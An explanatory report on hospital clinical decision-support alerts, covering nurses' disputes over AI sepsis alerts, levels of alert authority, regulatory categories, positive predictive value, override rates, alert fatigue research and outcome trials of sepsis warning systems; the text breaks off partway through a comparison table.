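# Clinical decision-support alerts in hospitals and the authority to override them

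## What is a clinical alert, and when does it direct rather than inform?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that uses patient data to give hospital staff a warning, a prediction or a recommendation about care. An alert is a CDS message to a member of staff about a particular patient or order, such as a warning to a pharmacist that two drugs interact or to a nurse that a patient may be getting worse. Hospitals have had alerts on prescriptions for decades, and many have since added alerts from statistical models trained on past patients' records. Staff may follow an advisory alert or set it aside on their own judgement. They must act on a directive alert unless a stated condition, or another person, releases them. An override is a decision by staff not to do what an alert recommends or requires. Much of the dispute between nurses, physicians, hospitals and regulators is about who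 may override an alert and what they risk by doing so.

Two American nurses have told reporters about disagreeing with alerts that they felt bound to obey. Both cases involve sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that can damage the organs. UC San Diego Health's *Artificial intelligence has the potential to transform medical care* puts the toll at about 350,000 deaths a year in the United States. Early treatment matters a great deal, but the early indications are spread across vital signs, laboratory results and medical history, and many other illnesses produce them too.

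In June 2023, Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, told the Wall Street Journal about an alert that marked one of her patients as septic. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises her account. Beebe was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia, a cancer that disturbs the blood counts doctors use to detect infection. She said hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol once the software had flagged a patient, that only a physician could approve an override, and that she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood, although doing so could expose the patient to infection and add to his costs. The test came back negative. Doctors order many tests to rule things out, so the result does not prove that testing was a mistake, but Beebe's judgement of the patient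 was more accurate than the alert.

UC Davis described its rules differently. It told the Journal that algorithms are a starting point for clinical assessment, and that it recommends protocols such as the blood draw but does not require them. It said nurses do not face discipline for an override "unless it is something that is blatantly against standards of care." A nurse who feels strongly that the protocol makes no sense for a patient should, it said, use clinical judgement and contact the physician.

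Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a dispute over a sepsis alert at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, where Adam Hart has been a nurse for 14 years. An ambulance had brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who supervises the other nurses on a shift, told Hart to put her in a room immediately, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, in line with the protocol. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. He warned that because her kidneys were failing, the usual large volume of fluid could collect in her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the instruction, and Hart refused. A physician who had overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. A hospital spokesperson declined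 to discuss the case but said that the hospital regards AI as a tool that supports its care teams' judgement and does not supersede it.

Both stories rest on the word of the nurse who told them, and Hart's differs from an earlier report on the treatment given. Perrone (2025), in *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, an Associated Press report from almost a year earlier, says the patient received a slow infusion of fluids after the physician intervened, and doesn't mention dopamine. The two versions agree on everything that matters for authority: the flag, the protocol, the nurse's objection, the supervisor's insistence and the physician's change of plan. The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, also lists the case, but its entry, *Incident 1374* (2026), doesn't give the date of the event or the maker of the software. Nobody outside the hospital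 can therefore check how the alert worked or how often it was right.

### From patient data to a message

Every alert is based on the data a hospital's computers hold about a patient. COMPOSER, a sepsis warning system at UC San Diego, continuously examines more than 150 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results, medications and medical history, according to Ya Libnan's *When every minute matters* (2026). That is more than a busy nurse can keep track of. But Ziad Obermeyer, who studies medical algorithms at Berkeley, told Scientific American that the record leaves out things clinicians rely on, such as how patients answer questions and how they walk.

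The software then turns the data into a result in one of two ways. In a rule-based alert, people have written down the condition in advance, such as a prescription that exceeds the legal limit, or a temperature and heart rate that both exceed set values. Anyone who knows the rule can check by hand whether the alert should have appeared. In a machine-learned alert, a program has worked out from thousands of earlier patients how much weight to give each variable, and it usually produces a risk score. The score may draw on combinations that no clinician would think to look for, and it may be much harder to explain. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, grades software by how explainable it is in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025). The scale runs from a decision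 tree that a user can follow branch by branch, through partly explained outputs, to a "black box" too complex for its intended audience. Beebe's complaint to the Journal was about a black-box alert. She had to act even though she could not know why the algorithm had marked her patient as septic.

A score becomes an alert when it crosses a threshold, which somebody has to set by deciding how many false alarms the hospital will accept in order to miss fewer sick patients. Somebody also has to decide what the alert contains. At UC Davis, nurses on a bone marrow transplant unit tried a chest sensor called BioButton. Beebe told Scientific American that its notifications flagged changes in vital signs without specifics, and that she often followed them up and found nothing. Before the trial, the nurses had also asked how quickly they would have to respond to an alert, and by her account the hospital's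 leaders had few clear answers. UC Davis ended the trial after about a year and said that the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitors.

The same score also has very different consequences depending on who sees it first, because that person may be unable to examine the patient or may lack the authority to order or withhold treatment. COMPOSER alerts a nurse, who reviews the patient and can bring the concern to a physician, who decides on treatment. Passing an alert, or a disagreement about one, to someone with more authority or skill is called escalation, and hospitals often set a time limit for it. At Kaiser Permanente in California, a central monitoring team generates the alerts and passes them to the wards.

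Finally, staff act or decline to act, and the system records the time of the alert, the response, and sometimes a reason that the user picked from a list or typed in. Hospitals use these records to evaluate the alerts and can also use them to evaluate staff.

### Six levels of authority

Alerts differ in how hard they make it for staff to do something other than what the alert suggests. The weakest form is the passive display, such as a coloured score in a column of the patient list, which does not interrupt staff or require a response.

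A soft stop interrupts an action but lets the user continue, often after giving a reason. For example, a doctor who orders a spinal scan for ordinary back pain may be prompted to consider whether it is necessary, then type a justification and proceed. A hard stop prevents the action, or allows it only with a third party's approval. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives the example of an order that can go ahead only after a call to a pharmacist or a medical specialist. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* explains that some hospitals use hard stops to block laboratory tests for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea, because highly sensitive tests also detect it in patients who carry it without being ill from it.

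Researchers use "soft stop" and "hard stop" inconsistently, which makes their results hard to compare. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders* treats an alert as a soft stop if it asks for a reason. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* calls an alert a hard stop if the prescriber must respond before continuing, so the same alert could be soft in one paper and hard in the other. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* found the term "hard stop" applied to both a click-through alert and a true block. The more useful test is whether the user can proceed without involving anyone else. If typing a reason is enough, the user still has the authority to decide.

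The software pre-selects a default order or places it automatically, without interrupting the prescriber, and the order stands unless someone removes it. After North Carolina limited opioid prescriptions by law, for example, some hospitals had their systems fill in a supply of three, five or seven days. A prescriber can normally change a default more easily than get past a hard stop. The default still ranks higher because doing nothing produces the recommended result, whereas doing nothing at a hard stop produces no order.

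A protocol is a hospital rule that fixes what staff do when a condition, such as an alert, is met, so the authority to direct them comes from the hospital rather than the software. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on the rapid response team at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, told Scientific American that hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert from the monitoring team, although he estimates that about half are false. He told his union's magazine (National Nurses United, 2024) that he must also call the attending physician, that both of them must write a report, and that false alerts can take him nearly an hour. Kaiser replies that its tools support clinicians, that decisions remain with care teams, and that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors the systems. Both accounts can be true, because the policy as Mitchell describes it requires staff to look at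 the patient and report but leaves treatment open. The protocol Beebe described also called for a test, and Hart's called for treatment.

Automatic execution removes the human step between alert and action. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reports on a system evaluated by Nahass and colleagues in which the alert activates the rapid response team, a group of clinicians who go to patients whose condition is worsening. No ward nurse has to decide whether to call, but the clinicians who arrive still choose the treatment. IMDRF gives an example of automatic treatment, software that reads a continuous glucose monitor and sets a patient's background insulin dose without waiting for anyone. IMDRF distinguishes full autonomy from supervised operation, in which the software acts without approval but a user can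 intervene or stop it.

### How advice becomes an order

The computer screen alone rarely determines which of these levels applies. A soft stop, or even a passive display, becomes a directive alert once a hospital policy attaches a required action to it, a supervisor insists on that action, or staff believe they will be disciplined for not taking it. The window that Beebe saw may have been one she could close with a click. In Hart's case, the policy and the supervisor together made the alert directive, with no need for a hard stop. The flag indicated possible sepsis, the protocol called for fluids, and the charge nurse told a particular nurse to give them to a particular patient.

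Beebe and UC Davis agree that a nurse who doubts the alert should contact a physician, but they disagree about what the call is for. Beebe understood it as a request for permission, with the protocol in force until the physician agreed. The hospital describes it as part of the nurse's own exercise of judgement. The same alert is therefore directive on Beebe's account and advisory on the hospital's. Written policy could settle which of them had the rules right, but not how a nurse who believes the rule is strict will behave. The hospital also makes an exception for acts "blatantly" against standards of care, which leaves the nurse to guess which acts qualify.

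Other nurses report a similar uncertainty. In a National Nurses United survey of 1,042 registered nurses, also reported by Becker's Hospital Review, 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in their patients' best interest. Of that group, roughly 250 people, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The union campaigns for a right to override, and the answers reflect nurses' understanding of the rules, which may differ from the actual rules. That understanding still matters a good deal in deciding whether an alert directs or informs.

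### What regulators mean by "inform" and "drive"

*Software as a Medical Device* (2014), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), sorts software by what its information is for and how serious the patient's condition is. Software informs clinical management if its output will not trigger an immediate or near-term action, as when it gathers a patient's results in one place or lists treatment options. It drives clinical management if its output guides the next test or treatment, for example by picking out early signs of a disease or supporting the safe use of a medicine. It treats or diagnoses if staff or connected devices will use its output to take immediate or near-term action, such as delivering a therapy or detecting a disease. Together, the two factors give four categories, from I for the lowest impact to IV for the highest.

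| What the software does | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | I | I | II |
| Drives | I | II | III |
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

The kind of sepsis alert that Beebe and Hart describe fits most naturally in category III, because it detects early signs of a critical condition. Software can "drive" clinical management in the forum's sense without directing it, since every nurse and physician can remain free to ignore the software.

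The categories also do not reflect how a hospital uses the product, because they depend on the manufacturer's statement of intended use. An advisory alert therefore stays in the same category even if a hospital makes it compulsory. The forum lists the user's level of reliance on the output among the factors that affect patient safety, but leaves it out of the categories. The 2025 document addresses the problem somewhat more directly. It includes questions about whether users have time to review the basis for an output, whether frequent messages might desensitise them, and whether the output is the only information driving the next action. Neither document is a regulatory classification, and national laws define CDS in their own ways.

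### How often an alert is right

Whether staff should be required to act on an alert depends partly on how often the alert is right. Three measures describe an alert's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom the system raises an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it does not. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are right. A nurse who sees an alert needs to know the PPV, which can be far lower than the sensitivity and specificity that manufacturers and researchers often report first.

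Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have sepsis, and its warning system has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The system flags 40 of the patients with sepsis and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 950 patients without sepsis, which is 95 people.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

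The PPV is 40 divided by 135, or about 30%, so about seven in ten alerts are wrong, even though most people would call the system fairly accurate. The alerts are still informative, because a patient with an alert has a 30% chance of sepsis, compared with 5% for the hospital as a whole and about 1% for patients without an alert. An alert is therefore an excellent reason to examine a patient, but a much weaker reason to start treatment without an examination.

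The general formula, with prevalence standing for the share of patients who have the condition, is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

PPV depends heavily on prevalence. On wards where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the same system raises 8 right alerts and 99 wrong ones, for a PPV of about 7%. Where 200 in 1,000 have sepsis, the PPV is about 67%. A PPV from one emergency department is therefore a poor guide to what nurses on a general ward will experience.

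A hospital can raise the PPV by raising the threshold, but the system will then miss more patients. If a stricter setting in the original example lowered sensitivity to 60% and raised specificity to 96%, staff would see 30 correct alerts and 38 false ones, a PPV of 44%, and the system would miss 20 patients instead of 10. The example also understates how many alerts staff may see, because it counts only one per patient. Systems that recalculate the score throughout a stay can raise several alerts about the same person.

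With an advisory alert, a nurse can examine the 95 wrongly flagged patients and take no further action for most of them. Under a protocol that nobody may override, all 95 get whatever it prescribes. An unneeded bedside check takes some staff time, but an unneeded blood draw or large volume of fluid exposes the patient to discomfort or risk.

PPV also doesn't measure whether the action attached to an alert is safe for the patient. Hart objected to the fluids that the protocol called for, and it is unclear from either published version of his story whether the woman turned out to have sepsis. If she did, the alert would count as correct in calculating PPV, even though the treatment could still have put fluid in her lungs.

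## How often do staff override alerts, and is alert fatigue the reason?

Prescribers override most medication alerts. Independent reviewers who check the patients' records usually conclude that the prescriber was right, although the share of overrides they judge correct varies greatly by type of alert. The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, a decline in staff's response to alerts caused by too many alerts or too many unhelpful ones. However, researchers have rarely measured alert fatigue, and a prescriber who overrides an unhelpful alert may have considered it carefully.

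Nearly all of this evidence comes from medication alerts, which appear when a doctor or other prescriber orders a drug. The alerts in these studies generally let the prescriber continue, so the override rates show what prescribers do when they are free to decide.

### Override rates for different alerts

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. The table gives the lowest and highest results for five common types of alert. These figures come from the review's table of individual studies, which doesn't always match the ranges in its abstract.

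| Type of alert | Alerts that prescribers overrode | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

Reviewers consistently approve overrides of allergy and duplicate alerts. The prescriber often knows that the patient has taken the drug before without a reaction, or needs two strengths of the same medicine. Results for interactions and kidney function vary much more, partly because some of the studies are small. For example, the 0% for interactions comes from 15 overrides.

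The contrast between types also appears within a single hospital. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, studied three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate alerts. Reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate across all the alert types they assessed. The share was 98% for duplicate drugs and 96.5% for allergies, but 26.4% for alerts suggesting a different drug because of the patient's age and 2.2% for those suggesting one because of the patient's kidney function.

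Poly and colleagues list the same study with an override rate of 46.2%, the lowest in their review. The two figures probably cover different sets of alerts. A hospital that compares its own override rate with a published one therefore needs to know which alerts the published rate includes.

Studies from other countries also report frequent overrides and many unhelpful alerts. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, observed prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital, who overrode 69% of 199 alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) examined a system that raised 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders, or about one for every ten orders. Reviewers judged only 28 of the 382 alerts they checked (7.3%) to be clinically relevant. The researchers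 had picked 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so alerts across the whole system were probably clinically relevant more often.

*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a rapid review of 33 articles by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), also found high and varied override rates. It concluded that the share of overrides that were appropriate depended largely on the type of alert. But it found moderate-strength evidence that computerised ordering with medication alerts reduces medication errors, and low-strength evidence that it prevents injuries from drugs.

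These findings are compatible because an alert system can help even if staff override most of its alerts. If prescribers override 900 of 1,000 alerts, the other 100 may still include warnings about several serious mistakes. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a review of 69 studies, found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of them. All four studies that isolated the effect of allergy alerts found an improvement, even though allergy overrides are nearly always appropriate. Interaction alerts improved prescribing in only five of ten studies.

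Only 10 or 11 of the 69 studies reported patient outcomes (the review gives both numbers), and seven of those found a benefit. Many of the 69 also had weak designs. More than half compared prescribing before and after a hospital introduced an alert, and few of the non-randomized studies accounted for seasonal changes.

### How reviewers decide that an override was right

An override is appropriate if independent reviewers judge it clinically right. A study by Wong and colleagues, one of the 23 that Poly and colleagues include, shows how reviewers decide this and what happens to patients after an override. It covered six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston between July 2016 and April 2017.

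The researchers wrote criteria for each type of alert, using guidelines, earlier studies and the experience of a group from several professions. The criteria took account of whether the patient had tolerated the drug before, already took it at home, or was receiving it only for comfort at the end of life. Two clinical pharmacists independently applied the criteria to each override. They agreed on 92.1% of cases, with a kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 being perfect. If the pharmacists could not settle a disagreement by discussion, a physician gave a third opinion.

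When the patient had received the drug, other reviewers looked for an adverse drug event (an injury from the use of a medicine). They did not know whether the pharmacists had approved the override, so this judgement could not influence their search.

Prescribers in the six units overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts. The researchers reviewed 2,448 of the overrides and judged 81.6% appropriate. The patient received the drug in 1,636 cases, and reviewers found 56 possible or definite adverse drug events. There were 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were about six times as high when the override was inappropriate.

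The sixfold difference is good evidence that the reviewers could identify dangerous overrides, but it doesn't measure how many patients were injured by overrides. Only four of the 56 events were definite, and the rest could have had other causes. Thirty-six of the 56 were prolonged QT intervals, a change on a heart tracing that raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm but often causes no immediate injury. One patient whose QT interval was already long on admission had a cardiac arrest after a prescriber overrode an interaction alert, and died a few days later. The reviewers classed the arrest as possibly related to the drugs.

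An earlier study in the hospital's intensive care units also found that harm was rare but more likely when the override was inappropriate. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary on AHRQ's patient safety website, PSNet, reports that the study covered more than 47,000 overridden alerts and identified seven adverse drug events from the sample. The vast majority of the overrides were appropriate and caused no harm.

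High agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that their criteria are right, because two people applying the same doubtful rule will often agree. Poly and colleagues list two studies of interaction alerts in outpatient care, both covering 2009 to 2011 with high kappas. Reviewers judged 12% of overrides appropriate in one study and 68.2% in the other.

Sampling may explain part of that gap. The study with the higher figure, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, in a system that had already screened out many unimportant interaction alerts. But the gap is so wide that the criteria probably differed too. Reviewers also work from the written record, which may leave out what the prescriber knew about the patient, and this could make a sound decision look careless.

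### Why the override rate is a poor guide

The intensive care figures also show that the override rate alone is a poor measure of whether overrides are appropriate. Prescribers overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts and 96.8% of dose alerts, but reviewers judged 87.5% of the kidney overrides they examined to be appropriate, against 43.9% of the dose overrides.

Most of the kidney alerts were bad. About half of the overrides that reviewers examined were of warnings about electrolytes such as potassium and magnesium, and the researchers considered those warnings clinically insignificant. Many other alerts flagged an acute kidney injury from which the patient was already recovering. The sensible response to this override rate is to fix or remove the alerts.

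Overrides of the interaction alerts are a better example of good judgement. Prescribers overrode 91.9% of these alerts, and reviewers approved of 82% of the overrides they examined. Most concerned combinations of drugs that can prolong the QT interval, often including haloperidol, a drug for severe agitation. A doctor may reasonably decide that the patient needs the drug despite the risk and that staff can watch the heart tracing. Such an alert can be worth showing even if doctors usually override it, because it may prompt the monitoring that makes the override safe.

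The dose overrides look more like a dangerous habit. Most were for benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives, and fewer than half of the orders specified when to withhold the drug, such as when the patient had low blood pressure. But the sample contained only 41 overrides and doesn't represent all dose alerts. PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides* describes another intensive care study in which insulin was the most common drug and reviewers considered almost 90% of overrides appropriate. Besides habit, inappropriate overrides may come from gaps in knowledge or mistakes about the particular patient.

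The share of appropriate overrides can also mislead, as a comparison with the hospital's older software shows. Until 2015 the hospital used a system that its own staff had built and refined. In the earlier intensive care study, which used data from 2009 to 2011, prescribers overrode 74.4% of kidney alerts, and only 27% of those overrides were appropriate. The hospital then moved to a commercial system without the local refinements, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. The share of appropriate kidney overrides rose to 87.5%, largely because the new system produced so many alerts that deserved an override. The two studies did not examine identical alerts, but they suggest that a rise in this figure may mean either that prescribers have improved or that the alerts have got worse.

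### What counts as alert fatigue

The intensive care results show that poor alert quality is enough to explain many overrides. Alert fatigue is the more specific claim that the flow of alerts has made staff worse at responding, so that they also miss or dismiss important alerts.

In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated a rule for deciding whether alert fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy, which measures a possible cause of fatigue rather than fatigue itself. Twelve of the 22 reviews reported how many alerts staff received and ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

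Ray and colleagues explain how an override rate can lead a hospital to choose the wrong remedy. If staff were tired of alerts in general, they would probably override every type at a similar rate. In one study they discuss, interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. Prescribers may therefore have misjudged interactions in particular, or the design of the alerts may have hidden how serious the interactions were. A hospital that responded by showing fewer interaction alerts could make patients less safe, when it needed to make the danger clearer.

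Another proposed measure of alert fatigue is a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an established baseline, after allowing for other influences on how staff respond. A hospital would record how often staff respond appropriately to alerts over an initial period, then keep checking. A temporary fall during a busy winter would not count, nor would a rise in overrides that reviewers considered appropriate.

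This is a clear improvement on counting overrides, but Ray and colleagues describe it as a hypothesis that needs testing. It would also take a lot of work, because somebody has to judge the responses, and medication systems can produce thousands of alerts a week. A more basic problem is that staff at most hospitals have received alerts for years. A doctor already in the habit of closing them may show no further decline, so the measure would miss some of the most fatigued people.

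Other researchers define fatigue by how staff feel. *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* calls it a mental state that results when alerts take too much time and mental energy. The same person can be fatigued under one definition but not the other. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, one participant said that the hospital's alerts were ineffective and that staff didn't rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved there." That participant does not feel worn down, but if staff there once responded well to alerts and have since stopped looking at them, patients face the same risk as if the staff were exhausted.

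### Overload or desensitisation?

Cognitive overload and desensitisation could each make staff less responsive to alerts. Under cognitive overload, staff miss important information because they receive more than they have the time or attention to sort. With desensitisation, they respond less to an alert after seeing it repeatedly, even if the total number of alerts is manageable. A hospital could relieve overload by showing fewer alerts, but might counter desensitisation by changing how a familiar alert looks.

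In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both ideas with records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and about 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders. Acceptance of drug alerts was below 1%, too low to fall much further, so the clearest results concern the reminders.

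To test for overload, the researchers compared clinicians who received many alerts with clinicians who received few. The likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. The number of patients and visits made no difference, so being busy did not in itself seem to make clinicians less responsive.

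To test for desensitisation, researchers followed six newly introduced reminders for at least six months each. If repeated exposure wears down the response, acceptance should start high and then decline. Only one reminder, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, showed that pattern, probably because many patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season.

Ancker and colleagues conclude that their results are consistent with overload but do not support desensitisation. The case for overload is weaker than it looks, because other explanations fit the same data. A clinician who sees five reminders during a short visit may act on the most urgent one and leave the others for later, which lowers acceptance per reminder even though the clinician has set priorities sensibly. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 87.9% of the later repeats. They may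 have stopped reading it, or the original reason may still have applied, as when a patient refuses the same vaccine again.

Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which also does not fit a simple overload theory. The researchers suggest that an unmeasured factor, such as patients taking many medicines, may explain this.

The evidence against desensitisation is limited too, because it comes from six reminders. Ancker and colleagues themselves cite a study in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. They also tested only whether responses to a new alert declined gradually. They count repeated alerts as part of overload because staff must spend effort sorting them, but one could equally call the effect of repeats desensitisation to a message that has stopped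 being useful.

A third possibility is that staff learn how often alerts are right and act on them about that often, which psychologists call probability matching. Someone who finds one alert in ten useful may act on roughly one in ten. A low positive predictive value (PPV) would lead to this even without exhaustion or overload. It is still dangerous, because the alerts that the person acts on may not be the correct ones. The remedy would be better alerts, and reminding staff to be vigilant would probably achieve little.

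### Reducing alerts without losing the important ones

Hospitals can reduce the burden of alerts by sorting them by severity and interrupting staff only for the most serious, raising the threshold at which an alert appears, not repeating a warning that a prescriber has already considered, or sending some alerts to a pharmacist instead. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed studies of redesigned alerts and alerts that hospitals had tailored to clinical roles, and they consider both approaches promising.

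Hospitals can also use more of the patient's data to decide whether an alert is relevant. *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems* describes a children's hospital in Tennessee that suppressed some interaction alerts and filtered others using information from the patient's record. Interruptive interaction alerts fell by 40%. The intensive care study at Brigham and Women's suggests similar changes, such as not showing an alert for a single dose of potassium if a recent blood test showed the patient's level was within a set range.

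Clickbusters, a programme at Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC) in Nashville, covered a wider range of alerts. Volunteers chose an alert, reviewed its record and the clinical evidence behind it, discussed possible changes with the people affected, and tried those changes in a test version of the software. They competed for points and prizes. According to VUMC (2022), the programme's sponsors or the hospital's clinical committees decided on the recommended changes, an important safeguard because the game rewarded volunteers for their effect on the alert system. The programme removed some alerts, showed others to fewer people or in fewer situations, and left some unchanged.

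*Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, 2022) reports that weekly alerts fell by 15.43% after two rounds of the programme and reviews of 84 alerts. VUMC puts the reduction at 71,227 interruptive alerts a week. The programme removed a lot of wasted work, but these figures imply that the weekly total fell only from about 460,000 to about 390,000.

The main results of Clickbusters are fewer alerts, fewer clicks and more staff involvement, but these don't show whether patients were as safe afterwards. Removing an alert that was always wrong does no harm, but removing one that was right once in 200 times may allow a rare and serious error. A single hospital would struggle to detect a change in safety because definite harm is so uncommon. The intensive care study found only four definite adverse drug events among 1,636 overrides where the patient received the drug.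 One way to check is to keep a suppressed alert running silently, so that reviewers can see which warnings staff would have received and what happened to those patients.

AHRQ found moderate-strength evidence that improved or targeted medication alerts reduce both errors and adverse drug events. This suggests that hospitals can make patients safer by refining their alerts, but it doesn't show that every reduction in alerts is safe, because "improved or targeted" covers much more than removal. AHRQ also notes that researchers have generally measured the benefits and harms of alerts in different studies, which makes the net effect hard to estimate.

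Better design can also change how clinicians respond to alerts. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices*, a randomised trial in primary care, compared a commercial alert recommending a beta-blocker, a heart medicine, with a version the researchers had redesigned. Clinicians engaged with 62.3% of the redesigned alerts instead of dismissing them outright, compared with 28% of the commercial ones. They prescribed the drug after 15 of 106 redesigned alerts and none of the 59 commercial alerts. The trial was small, but it shows that poor alert design can cause a low response. The trial counted engagement as "adoption", but most adopted alerts did not lead to a prescription, so adoption rates can overstate how often alerts change prescribing.

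### AI filters and AI alerts

Machine learning could filter alerts more flexibly, by predicting which ones a prescriber will find useful and hiding the rest. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes filters that learn how individual prescribers respond to alerts. It reports that single-site studies have shown such filters to be feasible, but this does not show that they are safe in ordinary use.

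The risk is that a filter learns from wrong overrides as well as right ones. At Brigham and Women's, prescribers overrode kidney and dose alerts at almost exactly the same rate, although the kidney overrides were usually right and more than half of the dose overrides that reviewers examined were wrong. A filter trained only on overrides would probably hide both types of alert. It would also need data on reviewers' judgements or patient outcomes, which are much harder to collect than override records.

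Some researchers use AI to help people repair alerts, which avoids this problem because staff still decide what to change. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* applied the chatbot to seven alerts that Clickbusters volunteers had already reviewed. *Why do users override alerts?* used a language model to summarise the comments that staff leave when they override an alert. These comments can reveal faults that the override rate does not show, such as an alert that keeps appearing after a patient has stopped taking the drug.

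Much less is known about fatigue from AI warnings of sepsis or deterioration. Two of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined covered AI predictions of these conditions. Between them, they reported the number of alerts, their accuracy and how often staff accepted them, but neither measured fatigue or whether overrides were appropriate. There is more evidence on wearable monitors, which also warn staff about patients' vital signs. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) found 48 studies that examined alerts, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Frequent false alarms added to staff's work, and some staff ignored alarms or turned them off.

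The findings from medication alerts may not apply to deterioration alerts. A doctor can dismiss an interaction alert in a second, whereas a nurse who receives a deterioration alert may have to leave another patient to check. Each false alarm is therefore more disruptive, and fatigue could set in after fewer alerts. But a nurse who goes to the bedside can see whether the patient looks ill, and staff may trust an alert that is sometimes right more than one that is almost always irrelevant.

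Mandatory alerts also make fatigue harder to see. The medication studies cover staff who were free to override, so their distrust appears in the data. Nurses who believe they must follow a sepsis protocol, as Melissa Beebe did at UC Davis, may distrust an alert and still do everything it requires. A hospital would then record very few overrides and could conclude that its staff found the alerts useful. To find out, it would have to ask them, measure how quickly they respond, and check how often the required action helped the patient.

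## Do AI warnings of sepsis and deterioration help patients, and how much depends on who responds?

Some warning systems probably save lives, but the evidence is weaker than their published results suggest. Two large randomised trials, both published since December 2024, reported lower mortality where staff could see the warnings, although one result depends heavily on statistical adjustment. Most other studies compare patients before and after a hospital switched a system on, or patients whose alerts got a quick response with those whose alerts did not. Both comparisons can make a system look better than it is.

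Staff also have to act on a warning before it can help a patient, so each study tested an alert together with the people who received it and the response their hospital expected. The four main studies differ in all three, but in every one the clinicians decided on treatment themselves.

| System | Study design | Who saw the alert | What they had to do | Deaths in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | Randomised by hospital unit | The care team, on a passive display | Nothing | 0.55% with the system, 0.95% without |
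| SCREEN | Randomised by ward, in stages | Bedside nurse, charge nurse and physicians | Nurse tells a physician, who assesses the patient; both record it | 3.2% with alerts, 3.1% without; 15% lower risk with alerts after adjustment |
| COMPOSER | Before and after | Emergency department nurses | Choose a response, such as telling a physician | 9.5%, against a predicted 11.4% |
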